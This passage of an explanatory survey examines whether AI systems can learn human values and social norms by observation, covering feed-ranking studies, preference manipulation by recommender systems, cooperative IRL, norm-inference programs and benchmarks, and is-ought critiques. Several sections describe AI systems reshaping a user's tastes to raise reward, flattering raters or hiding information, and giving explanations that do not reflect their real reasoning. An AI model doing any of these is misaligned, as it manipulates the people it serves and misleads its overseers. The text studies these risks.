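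The researchers then picked the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that participant had rated. This selection contained less anger and hostility than the program's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feed calmer but not fairer, although a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that they would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

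Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared the importance each person gave to 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model found in posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one reverses the other. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, a fairly good match, but −0.15 with the values X's feed algorithm promoted from among those posts.

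| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies may explain part of this gap. If Ana replies to a post to tell its author he is wrong, the program counts her reply as a success and shows her more posts like it. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but if each had counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would have supplied about two thirds of the total weight. The evidence is thin. The researchers analysed 961 reactions from 149 people, probably including only about 65 replies, and they call for an experiment to test the cause. A repeat of the main study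 again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

### When the program changes what people want

A feed can also change the people whose reactions it learns from. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, and were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7 percent against 8.0). Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't change measurably.

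People who switched the ranked feed off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because these people kept following accounts they had found through the feed. An observer that infers Ana's politics from the accounts she follows may therefore be relying partly on what a ranking program showed her earlier, and not only on her own choices.

Another large experiment found no such effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. But the experiment reduced an existing exposure, and the results from X suggest that removing an exposure may have less effect than introducing it did.

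The experiment on X doesn't show that the program gained engagement by shifting people's views. But a reward can make such a shift worthwhile, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when it does. In the paper's model, the way a person judges outcomes can change over time, including through the program's own actions.

Suppose a film service picks what Ana watches on two evenings and scores each evening by how much she enjoys it at the time. She likes thrillers and dislikes celebrity gossip, but one evening of gossip would make her like it a lot.

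| Ana's taste | Enjoyment of a thriller | Enjoyment of a gossip show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −1 |
| After an evening of gossip | 2 | 11 |

Serving her existing taste on both evenings scores 4 + 4 = 8. Two evenings of gossip score −1 + 11 = 10, so the service does better by changing her taste than by satisfying it. It can learn to do this from experience, without anyone programming it to, because gossip on the first evening leads to a higher total.

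Whether this is good for Ana depends on which of her tastes we judge it by. Thrillers score higher under her original taste (8 to −2), and gossip scores higher under her new one (22 to 4). We can't dismiss the new taste as a product of manipulation from these numbers alone, because they would be the same if the service had shown her opera instead of gossip and she had learned to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a situation may not determine which influence is legitimate. The totals also assume that a point of enjoyment means the same under both tastes. That is doubtful, but a service that counts minutes watched makes the comparison automatically.

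Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which judgement should count, and find a fault in each. The table applies these rules to the film service. It assumes that Ana's taste would stay the same if the service showed her nothing, and that everyone would rate showing her nothing at 0.

| Rule | Which taste counts | Choice for Ana | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her taste at each moment | Gossip | Rewards changing her taste |
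| Final | Her taste at the end | Gossip | Permits almost any influence |
| Initial | Her taste at the start | Thrillers | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the service | Thrillers | Can't help her taste improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | Her taste at each moment, but the service may not alter how it develops | Thrillers | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
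| Myopic | Her present taste, one evening ahead | Thrillers | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One taste that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous | Every taste must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Not two evenings of gossip | Often allows only doing nothing |

Standard language model training resembles the final rule because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering raters or hiding information from them.

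Judging everything by the taste Ana starts with would not reliably fix the problem. If she had started with the taste for gossip, the service would have kept steering her back to it even after she had come to prefer thrillers. The rule can also push people away from where they started. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, unhappy.

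Making the program less far-sighted works in the film example because gossip earns fewer points if only the first evening counts. Clickbait, however, earns reward at once and loses trust later, so a program that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a long horizon also makes it worthwhile to influence people at a large initial loss. If gossip lost 50 points on the first evening instead of 1, changing Ana's taste would still earn more over nine evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with a single, irreversible change of taste.

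They remain cautiously hopeful, because people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes should count.

### An agent that does not know its own reward

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a different arrangement called cooperative IRL, a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function. The reward depends on the situation, both players' actions and a quantity θ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot never receives a score. It starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

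In this game, a frown from Ana is evidence about θ and does not itself lower the robot's reward. Preventing the frown would remove the evidence without improving the outcome. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance to her liking a run before dawn, which would be worth 4 points, and a 40 percent chance to her hating it, which would be worth −6. Booking the run without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. If asking subtracts half a point and she answers truthfully, asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The robot gains nothing by talking her into a yes, because her answer would no longer show whether she would like the run.

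The arrangement also gives Ana a reason to teach. Suppose she cooks two portions tonight, and the robot then fills the freezer with 18 soups, 18 stews or 10 of each. A soup is worth θ to her and a stew 1 − θ. Her θ is 0.48, so she slightly prefers stew. If she thought only of tonight, she would cook two stews, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that started with no idea of θ and took the stews as a sign of her favourite would learn only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 18 stews, worth 9.36 to her. If she cooks one of each and the robot understands this as a lesson, it makes 10 of each, worth 10, so she gives up 0.04 tonight to gain 0.64 later.

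IRL normally assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved with an example that such demonstrations are not always the best way to convey what someone wants, and robots in their simulations did better with people who taught. However, continuous observation mostly captures people who aren't teaching, so a robot that treats everything it sees as a lesson will infer too much from ordinary behaviour.

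The robot also needs an accurate model of how Ana's behaviour depends on θ. In the running example, it stops asking once it is more than about 92 percent sure that she would like the run, because the risk of a mistake is too small to justify losing half a point by asking. This is reasonable if its confidence is well founded, but if the confidence comes from a wrong model of her behaviour, the robot will book the run and may then explain away her complaints.

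In its basic form, cooperative IRL assumes that Ana knows θ and that θ never changes. This excludes people who are still finding out what they like, as well as the shift in the film example. A robot that assumed a fixed θ would treat her enjoyment of gossip on the second evening as evidence that she had liked gossip all along. The game also doesn't address the problem Byrnes raises, because it defines the robot as sharing Ana's reward without explaining how to build one that does.

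Such games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for everything it might later believe. Early tests therefore used small problems. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one in the block-building video game Minecraft. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, helped players construct buildings without knowing in advance which of more than 10^400 possible designs they were working on. It learned to predict the player's actions and the reward, and used those predictions to search for helpful moves. It beat assistants that had learned by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and human players needed fewer actions to finish a building with its help. Each design stayed fixed while the player worked on it, so the test doesn't show how such an assistant would behave if it could influence what the player wanted to build.

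## Tests of learning social rules from watching

An assistant that knows what Ana wants can still get her into trouble if it doesn't know the rules of the places she goes. A rule that everyone follows looks much like a habit that everyone shares, so an observer needs a way to tell them apart.

Suppose Ana wears smart glasses in an unfamiliar park, and her assistant has to work out whether a rule forbids crossing the grass. It assumes that 95 percent of people would keep to the path if there were a rule, and that 60 percent would do so anyway because the path leads to the gate. Five people walk past on the path. Each observation is 1.58 times (0.95/0.6) as likely if there is a rule, so together the five multiply the odds of a rule by about 10. If the assistant started with even odds, the probability of a rule is now 91 percent.

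This result depends heavily on the 60 percent, which is a guess about what people would do if there were no rule. After heavy rain, 95 percent might avoid the mud whether or not there was a rule. In that case, observing five walkers, or even five thousand, would not change the odds that a rule exists.

But suppose someone crosses the mud and a passer-by tells them off. If people scold 30 percent of trespassers where there is a rule and 1 percent where there isn't, the scolding multiplies the odds of a rule by 30 and makes the observer 97 percent sure there is one. In dry weather, after the first five walkers, a sixth who crosses the grass without being scolded would lower the probability of a rule from 91 to 47 percent, while a sixth who is scolded would raise it to 97 percent.

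Sanctions are limited evidence of a rule. The passer-by may just be bad-tempered, and people who never break a rule give nobody a reason to enforce it. Many records contain no sanctions. In the cooking game, the partner asked for onions but never scolded anyone for keeping them, so the difference in sharing between the groups can't show whether either group had a rule about sharing.

### Writing rules in logic

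*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a program that searches for rules instead of a reward function. The program writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language that combines "and", "or" and "not" with words about time, such as "always", "next" and "until". The rule in the park becomes "always: not on the grass".

The program is designed to pick short rules that people keep much better than they would by moving at random. It scores a violation by finding the fewest moments it would have to delete from the record for the rest to comply, with later moments counting for less. If Ana steps on the grass only at her fourth step, and γ = 0.9, her violation score is 0.9³ = 0.73. A random walker who spends half the time on the grass would average 5, and this large gap is evidence for the rule. A rule against flying would gain no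 support, because random walkers keep it too.

The researchers compared this approach with IRL in a simulation of a robot that looks after a sick person. The robot should give care once the person consents and stop when the person withdraws consent. Each signal has a 10 percent chance of occurring at each step, and the robot has to remember the last one between signals. A planner that knew the rule demonstrated it in 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard IRL program learned from these demonstrations. In each of 500 trials, the IRL robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 percent of steps, which is about as bad as choosing at random.

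Standard IRL failed because it rewards an action according to the current state, and the state didn't include which signal came last. An obvious objection is that one could simply add the last signal to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the rule. A program that stored the whole past would never see the same state twice. They accept that a program might learn what to remember while it learns the reward, but say that their method already does this. The objection is probably stronger now than it was in 2018, since an assistant that keeps written notes about its user could easily record the last request.

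The comparison is also one-sided, because the researchers ran IRL on the consent task but not their own norm-inference program. They say the program could find the rule in principle but would take a long time because the rule is complex. So the test shows that standard IRL can't represent this rule, but not that norm inference would discover it.

Kasenberg and colleagues ran their program in a second simulation, where agents moved around a grid of 16 squares with randomly chosen rewards. There were no rules to find, but the program inferred some anyway, and an agent that followed them often earned nearly as much as the original agent. The researchers count this as a success, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating something as if it had beliefs and desires can help to predict it even if it has none.

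That is reasonable if the aim is to predict or imitate behaviour. But if Ana's assistant has to determine whether the park has a rule, finding one where none exists is a mistake. The program makes this mistake because it compares people with random walkers, and anyone who dislikes mud will walk on the grass less often than a random walker. It would be better to compare people's behaviour with what the same people would do without a rule.

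Written rules have the advantage that people can read and correct them. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that training agents by trial and error with penalties does not guarantee what they learn.

### Rules that cost people something

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) study agents that assume everyone pursues their own interests but may also follow a shared set of rules. When others repeatedly give up something they want, the agents treat a rule as a likely explanation.

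Suppose an agent passes an apple tree on a neighbour's land. Eating an apple is worth 1 to the agent, and breaking a rule against taking one would reduce that value by 3. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, it leaves the apple alone 27 percent of the time without a rule against taking it and 88 percent of the time with one. Each time an observer sees the agent leave the apple, the observer's odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 3.3. But if the apple is rotten and eating it is worth −3, the agent would nearly always leave it even without a rule, so the odds rise by only 5 percent.

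The researchers tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents had special roles, such as cleaning the river or giving the cleaner apples in return. A newcomer played alongside three experienced agents who followed five rules. It considered 68 possible rules and accepted a rule once it was at least 95 percent sure of it.

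| Steps | Real rules it had accepted | Accepted rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

Three hundred steps is far fewer than the millions that some other methods need. But by the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly nine false rules along with four of the five real ones, and the proportion of false rules grew the longer it watched.

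Some of these errors were fairly harmless, because the candidate rules overlapped. An agent that must clean the river when it is 30 percent dirty will also clean it when it is 40 percent dirty, so the newcomer tended to learn both rules. Others were real misunderstandings. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55 percent dirty, so nobody moved around when it was dirtier than that, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then.

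The newcomer also missed a real duty. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner, but had to chase the cleaner around to do so and often failed. The newcomer couldn't distinguish a rule that is hard to keep from no rule at all, and after 300 steps it was on average only 40 percent sure that this duty existed.

In another test, agents died after a fixed time and novices replaced them. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role could disappear even when agents lived for 600. Everyone has to obey a ban all the time, so novices could learn it from any agent, whereas a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Ana's assistant would have the same difficulty if she were the only nurse or treasurer it ever saw.

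Rules that agents infer by mistake can also become real ones. When three agents with no established rules watched each other, they came to agree on some rules, many of which served no purpose. Each agent was motivated to follow the rules it inferred, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those rules existed.

### Inferring a rule from one action

Young children also infer rules that aren't there. In *Young children see a single action and infer a social norm*, Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello (2016) found that three-year-olds who watched an adult do something once could conclude that this was the right way to do it, even though the adult gave no sign of a rule. The children objected when someone else did it differently.

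A simple calculation shows why this goes too far. Suppose there are 20 things one could do with a new toy, and a rule is equally likely to require any of them. The chance of seeing the first adult do a particular one is 1 in 20 with or without a rule, so her action is evidence about what the rule would be, but not about whether there is one. A second adult doing the same thing is much better evidence that a rule exists. If 95 percent of people follow rules, such a match is about 18 times as likely with a rule as without one, provided the second adult isn't just copying the first.

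A child might still be right to guess that there is a rule, because adults have a lot of rules, following an unnecessary one usually does little harm, and other people will correct some of the mistakes. An assistant that only watches doesn't get these corrections. If it treated anything Ana's colleagues did even once as a rule, it would soon have a long list of false rules, and enforcing them would annoy people even more.

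### Learning from other people's sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a rule from a community that punishes those who break it. A newcomer controlled by a model enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, where six to ten agents are going about their business. One of 50 hidden rules applies. It might ban the use of an exit, require people to queue in a zigzag, or reserve some seats for people wearing a certain shirt colour. The rules are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on what it learned about cafés in training.

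Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to complete its own tasks, watch the others and write down what it thinks the rule is. The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer in new situations, some in different places. In every test, the shortest route breaks the rule, and the newcomer succeeds only if it finishes its task without a violation.

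The best model succeeded 55.3 percent of the time. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since replaced.

For a passive observer, the way the models failed matters more than their score. They sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but learned little from others' behaviour or the sanctions others received. An assistant that only watches is never sanctioned, so it would have to rely on the evidence these models used badly. It could instead act and see who objects, but Ana would probably be blamed for what it did.

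Li and colleagues also trained models to predict which actions the rule allowed, both for themselves and for others. This helped somewhat but hardly improved the models' ability to learn from other people's behaviour.

### The values behind a choice

Even without a rule, someone might keep off the grass because they care about the park. To infer a person's values, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first "ground" each value, which means finding its reward function for a particular setting.

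In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly slower motorway that uses less fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the motorway. An observer that saw only the choice might conclude that sustainability mattered more to the driver. The weights also depend on the units, so the same driver would need different weights if someone measured fuel on a different scale.

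The program learns the scores from experts who compare pairs of plans and judge how much better one serves a given value. It then watches a person's behaviour and uses maximum entropy IRL to find the weights that best reproduce it. The program therefore learns only the weights by watching, and people have to teach it what the values mean.

The researchers tested the program in two simulations. In the first, firefighters weighed professionalism, meaning good and safe practice, against saving as many lives as possible regardless of the consequences. The program recovered six sets of weights almost exactly. In the second, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's, and the program reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. For example, one driver gave comfort a weight of 0.33, efficiency 0.67 and sustainability 0, but the program inferred 0.41, 0.45 and 0.15.

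The error arose because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver's choices don't show which of the two the driver cares about. It did little harm in the simulation, where the inferred weights still correctly predicted 95 percent of this driver's preferences between random routes. It could matter more if the driver bought an electric car and the fastest roads were no longer the most economical.

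Both tests were also easier than real life. The program received each simulated person's complete policy instead of a sample of their behaviour, and these people acted only on their values, except when breaking ties. The model represented rules only through their effects, such as a chance of punishment for breaking them. An observer using this model in the park would therefore have to know already that people scold trespassers.

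In their work on whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let the program try out behaviour and ask simulated people to compare the results. In the firefighting simulation, this version matched 97 percent of people's judgements about new pairs of plans. A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons matched about 92 percent, but it produced useless behaviour. So a program can predict quite well which of two plans people will prefer and still make bad plans itself.

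### Norms in first-person video

All these programs receive a tidy description of who did what. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge what someone should do next from video recorded by a camera on that person's head. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance.

For each clip, a model wrote a suitable action and several plausible alternatives, and gave a reason for each action. The researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video, and two people checked each of the rest. This left 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. Each question has five options, one of which is "none".

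| Who answered | Correct action and reason |
|---|---|
| People | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model | 53.7% |
| Always the same option | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without the video | 22.1% |

These scores are from 2025, and newer models may well do better. In a sample of 100 questions, most of the models' errors came from poor judgement about norms, and fewer than a quarter came from misreading the scene. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent when it received five solved questions about similar situations, compared with 41.3 percent for randomly chosen examples.

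However, EgoNormia tests whether models know common norms, not whether they can learn new ones by watching. The models saw one frame per second, without sound, so they couldn't have heard anyone being told off. Rezaei and colleagues also note that everyone who checked the answers was from the United States.

Knowing a norm in one setting may not help much in another. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o was right 92.5 percent of the time about images involving five norms, but models did worse on rules about enforcing other rules. *NormViz* (2026) asked models whether behaviour in a picture would be acceptable in a particular country. Even with extra help understanding the pictures, the best model scored only 45.3 percent on the main measure.

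Models may also confuse what people are doing with what they should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) took 543 questions from EgoNormia and gave each an extra option describing something that happened in the video. Models often chose this option, which lowered their accuracy. An extra option describing an unrelated action didn't have this effect. An assistant with this weakness might see Ana's colleagues talking over each other in a meeting and advise her to join in.

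EgoNormia's official answers are open to dispute. When Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the answers for *NoRA*, the reviewers often disagreed with them, usually because an answer gave too little weight to safety or to coordinating with others. In one clip, someone was mowing a lawn, but the official answer was about clearing up later rather than mowing safely first.

In NoRA, models therefore have to suggest actions themselves and support each one with reasons and visible facts. Its 190 clips annotated by people average more than three reasonable actions each. When two people annotated the same 20 clips independently, their agreement was 0.81 out of 1 on which actions were reasonable, but only 0.61 on which one to take.

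## Arguments about whether observed conduct can show what people ought to do

When NoRA's reviewers disputed the official answer about mowing a lawn, they were arguing about what the person should do, and counting more votes would not settle that argument. Which norms a group holds is a fact an observer can investigate, but whether those norms are justified is a separate question. For example, someone can accept either "most people here think lying is wrong" or "lying is wrong" while rejecting the other.

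Suppose Ana lives in a town of 1,000 adults, each of whom owes a yearly school tax of 200. Each payment of 200 is worth 0.30 to every adult, or 300 across the town. If everyone paid, each adult would pay 200 and receive a benefit worth 300. But each payer gets back only 0.30 from their own payment, and 950 of the adults hide their income and pay nothing. Nearly all of them say the tax is fair. Ana asks her assistant, which has watched the town for a year, to fill in her tax return.

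It is hard to tell which norm the town holds. People may have a norm of paying that they break, or a norm of calling the tax fair while expecting nobody to pay it, or they may be willing to pay once others do. A longer record could help the assistant decide between these explanations, but it could not infer from the right one whether Ana ought to pay.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue that a machine that takes its values from observed behaviour makes a logical mistake. They give the example of someone who reasons that few people tell the truth, so not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion might even be correct, but it doesn't follow, because it is an ethical claim and the premise is not.

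A valid argument can have ethical words in its conclusion even if its premises have none. For example, if few people tell the truth, it follows that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. But the premise supports only the first half, so it gives no reason to think deception is ethical. Kim and colleagues therefore say that if an ethical conclusion is supported entirely by its premises, at least one of those premises must be ethical too.

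One account calls alignment "mimetic" when a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say about values, and "anchored" when designers tie its behaviour to something worth having for its own sake, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from the exceptions that moral philosophers recognise. Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows the danger of mimetic alignment. It learned from Twitter users, and when some sent it racist messages, it began to reply in the same way until Microsoft shut it down.

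A robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians do so. The same method, applied to a jostling New York crowd, would have produced what Kim and colleagues call a "demon wheelchair". They credit the wheelchair's good behaviour partly to its designers, who had let it watch considerate people. Someone who chooses whom a machine should watch has already made a judgement about good conduct.

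A defender of mimetic alignment could supply the missing premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but object that most people cheat a little, which would do harm if machines copied it. They also call the premise self-defeating, since people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. Both objections are strong against copying conduct but much weaker against a premise about the values people would defend after careful thought, because few people would be ashamed to share those values.

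### Principles that observation can test

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid in which ethical principles set the conditions an action must meet to be right, and observation determines whether it meets them. The principle they explain most fully, generalisation, starts from the idea that reasons that justify an action for one person also justify it for anyone to whom they apply. A person must therefore be able to believe rationally that their reasons could still hold if everyone acted on them.

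Take an ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, emergency or not. The driver's plan has a reason C (the siren will get the ambulance there sooner) and an action A (use the siren). The principle turns this plan into a test proposition, where a is the driver and x is any driver:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow means that x takes C to justify A, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". So the driver must be able to believe rationally that all ambulances could use their sirens on every trip that a siren would shorten, and that the siren would still shorten this one. Researchers can test whether this is so. If most motorists would stop giving way to sirens that sounded all day, the driver's reason would disappear once everyone acted on it, so the proposition would be false and the plan unethical.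 A plan to use the siren only for emergencies would presumably pass, since motorists do give way under roughly that arrangement.

The principle is a test applied to facts about the motorists. Sometimes the relevant facts are the drivers' own norms. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and others expect this and make room. Elsewhere, doing this would cause a crash. A second principle, that an action should produce at least as much total benefit as any other ethical action available, therefore has different implications in the two places. An autonomous car would have to learn the local norm to act rightly, although the norm is not right simply because drivers hold it.

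In Ana's town, the assistant could apply the hybrid's first test only if it knew why each person evades tax, which the tax returns do not show. Suppose Ben evades because he would save 200 and the school would stay open anyway. If everyone acted on that reason, the school would have no money and would close, so his plan fails the first test. Chen evades because a payment of 200 would bring back only 0.30. That remains true when everyone evades, so Chen's plan passes the first test. It fails the second because paying would create 300 of benefit at a cost of 200, so both people ought to pay, but for different reasons.

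Kim and colleagues present their principles as conditions that an ethical action must meet, but they don't try to prove them in the paper or say that they are the only conditions. Someone who rejects the principle about total benefit could accept every fact about the town and still excuse Chen. The hybrid makes it easy to see where such a person disagrees, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### Reasons, history and alternatives

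Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, make a related case against IRL in particular. People judge an action by the person's intentions and reasons, the norms that applied, and what the person could have done instead, as well as by the physical movements involved. Opposite movements can satisfy the same norm, as when one person helps somebody in pain by running for a nurse and another helps by staying to hold their hand.

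The most technical of their objections is that what an act means can depend on its history. In Ana's town, a payment of 200 in June might be this year's tax, last year's tax or a gift to the school, and only the earlier records show which. The robot carer later illustrated the same problem when it lost track of whether its patient had consented.

Alternatives are a less clear-cut case. If Ana pays, we may want to know whether she would have done so without the threat of an audit, and if she evades, whether she could have afforded to pay. Reward functions are meant partly to answer such questions, since they should predict behaviour in circumstances that haven't occurred. But when several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, they may predict different behaviour in the circumstances that matter for blame.

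People must also be able to question an agent's reasons. Arnold and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it is standing in a queue. It might say that it has learned to associate the words with the behaviour, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A person can dispute the last two answers, for instance by pointing out that the tickets have sold out. A reward fitted to movements contains no such answer, and its designers can't easily find which part of it caused a mistake. Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms explicitly in logic, as in the norm-inference program that two of them later tested, and letting the agent pursue rewards only within those norms.

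This objection has lost some force since 2017, because an assistant built on a language model can read the town's history and explain its advice at any length. But Spizzirri (2025) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a system may learn to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decision. If Ana's assistant copied her neighbours' returns and then wrote a justification, her objections to the justification would not address the real reason for the advice.

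### Choice, commitment and value

Like much of economics, IRL assumes that what people choose shows what they prefer. Sen (1973) challenged that assumption in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* and developed the challenge in the 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that the later essay depends on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that other people's fortunes affect how well off you are. In Sen's example, quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), if knowing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy, but if you feel no worse off, think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, you have a commitment.

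Three of the 50 people who pay the school tax might file identical returns. One fears an audit, one can't bear the thought of cold classrooms, and one, Dora, would feel fine either way but thinks evasion is wrong. A standard IRL program would assign paying the higher Q in all three cases. An assistant could make the second person happier by hiding news about the school. Dora would gain nothing from that, and would probably be angry if she found out.

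An economist might reply that Dora prefers to pay, all things considered. If that is what "preference" means, her choice does reveal her preference. But then satisfying her preferences is not the same as making her better off, and an assistant that equates the two will misjudge what she gains. Sen describes commitment as driving "a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

Sen also thought that people rank their own preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more", and who would therefore prefer to have different tastes. Some of the 950 evaders may likewise wish they were people who paid. Sen concluded that finding out how far people act from commitment requires "introspection and discussion" as well as watching their choices. He accepted that how much this matters depends on the subject, and it probably matters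 far more for paying taxes than for choosing sandwiches.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an observer that knows only the preferences won't know how to extend them to new situations. Words such as "fair", "helpful" and "novel" both describe and evaluate, and applying them takes work. To decide whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it.

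Their second argument is that some values have no common scale. Suppose Ana has to choose between a democracy where she would risk severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. An observer using the Boltzmann rule cannot represent this. If it thinks she is equally likely to choose either, it must give them the same Q. At β = 1, it will then predict that adding a bonus worth 1 to the rich country raises the chance of her choosing it from 50 to 73 percent. But Ana may be just as torn after the bonus. An observer could detect this by watching the same choice many times, but people rarely emigrate more than once or twice.

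Spizzirri goes further and calls the assumption that people have a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". Spizzirri is right that the assumption is a substantial one, but relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's disputed view that values can't all be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are more moderate, think a single reward is a reasonable model for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to using it for an assistant that accompanies someone through life.

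Part of the trouble is how researchers use the word "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that alignment research has no concrete theory of human values and has tacitly borrowed one from economics. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends that researchers who measure only general preferences avoid the phrase "human values" unless they can justify treating those preferences as values. Recovering every preference in Ana's town might still reveal very little about what its residents mean by "fair".

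### Predicting what people want without copying them

Stuart Russell, who posed the inverse problem in 1998, holds that a machine should predict what people want and need not copy what they do. A robot that learns Ana wants coffee should make her a cup, and has no reason to want one itself. This is a strong reply to the examples of Tay and the demon wheelchair, because both machines copied people's conduct.

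It also answers an example from Arnold and colleagues, in which a shop sells a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to the customer, and a shoplifter who is caught loses 100. Buying the trinket is worth 30 to the customer. Stealing it is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught, so stealing is worth more whenever p is below 30 percent. They say that an agent trained by IRL on such customers would learn to shoplift. That is true if the agent adopts the inferred reward as its own. A machine of Russell's kind would learn that the customer wants a trinket and doesn't want to pay or be punished. It could learn just as easily that the shopkeeper wants the money.

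Russell's reply also works in Ana's town. A machine that copied people would evade the tax, but one that inferred what they want would find that residents like having a school, that evaders don't pay because a single payment does so little for the payer, and that everyone would be better off if everyone paid. Even an evader, who now gets 15 from the 50 people who pay, would gain 85. The machine might suggest that employers deduct the tax from wages, which it could not have learned by imitation because nobody in the town has ever done it.

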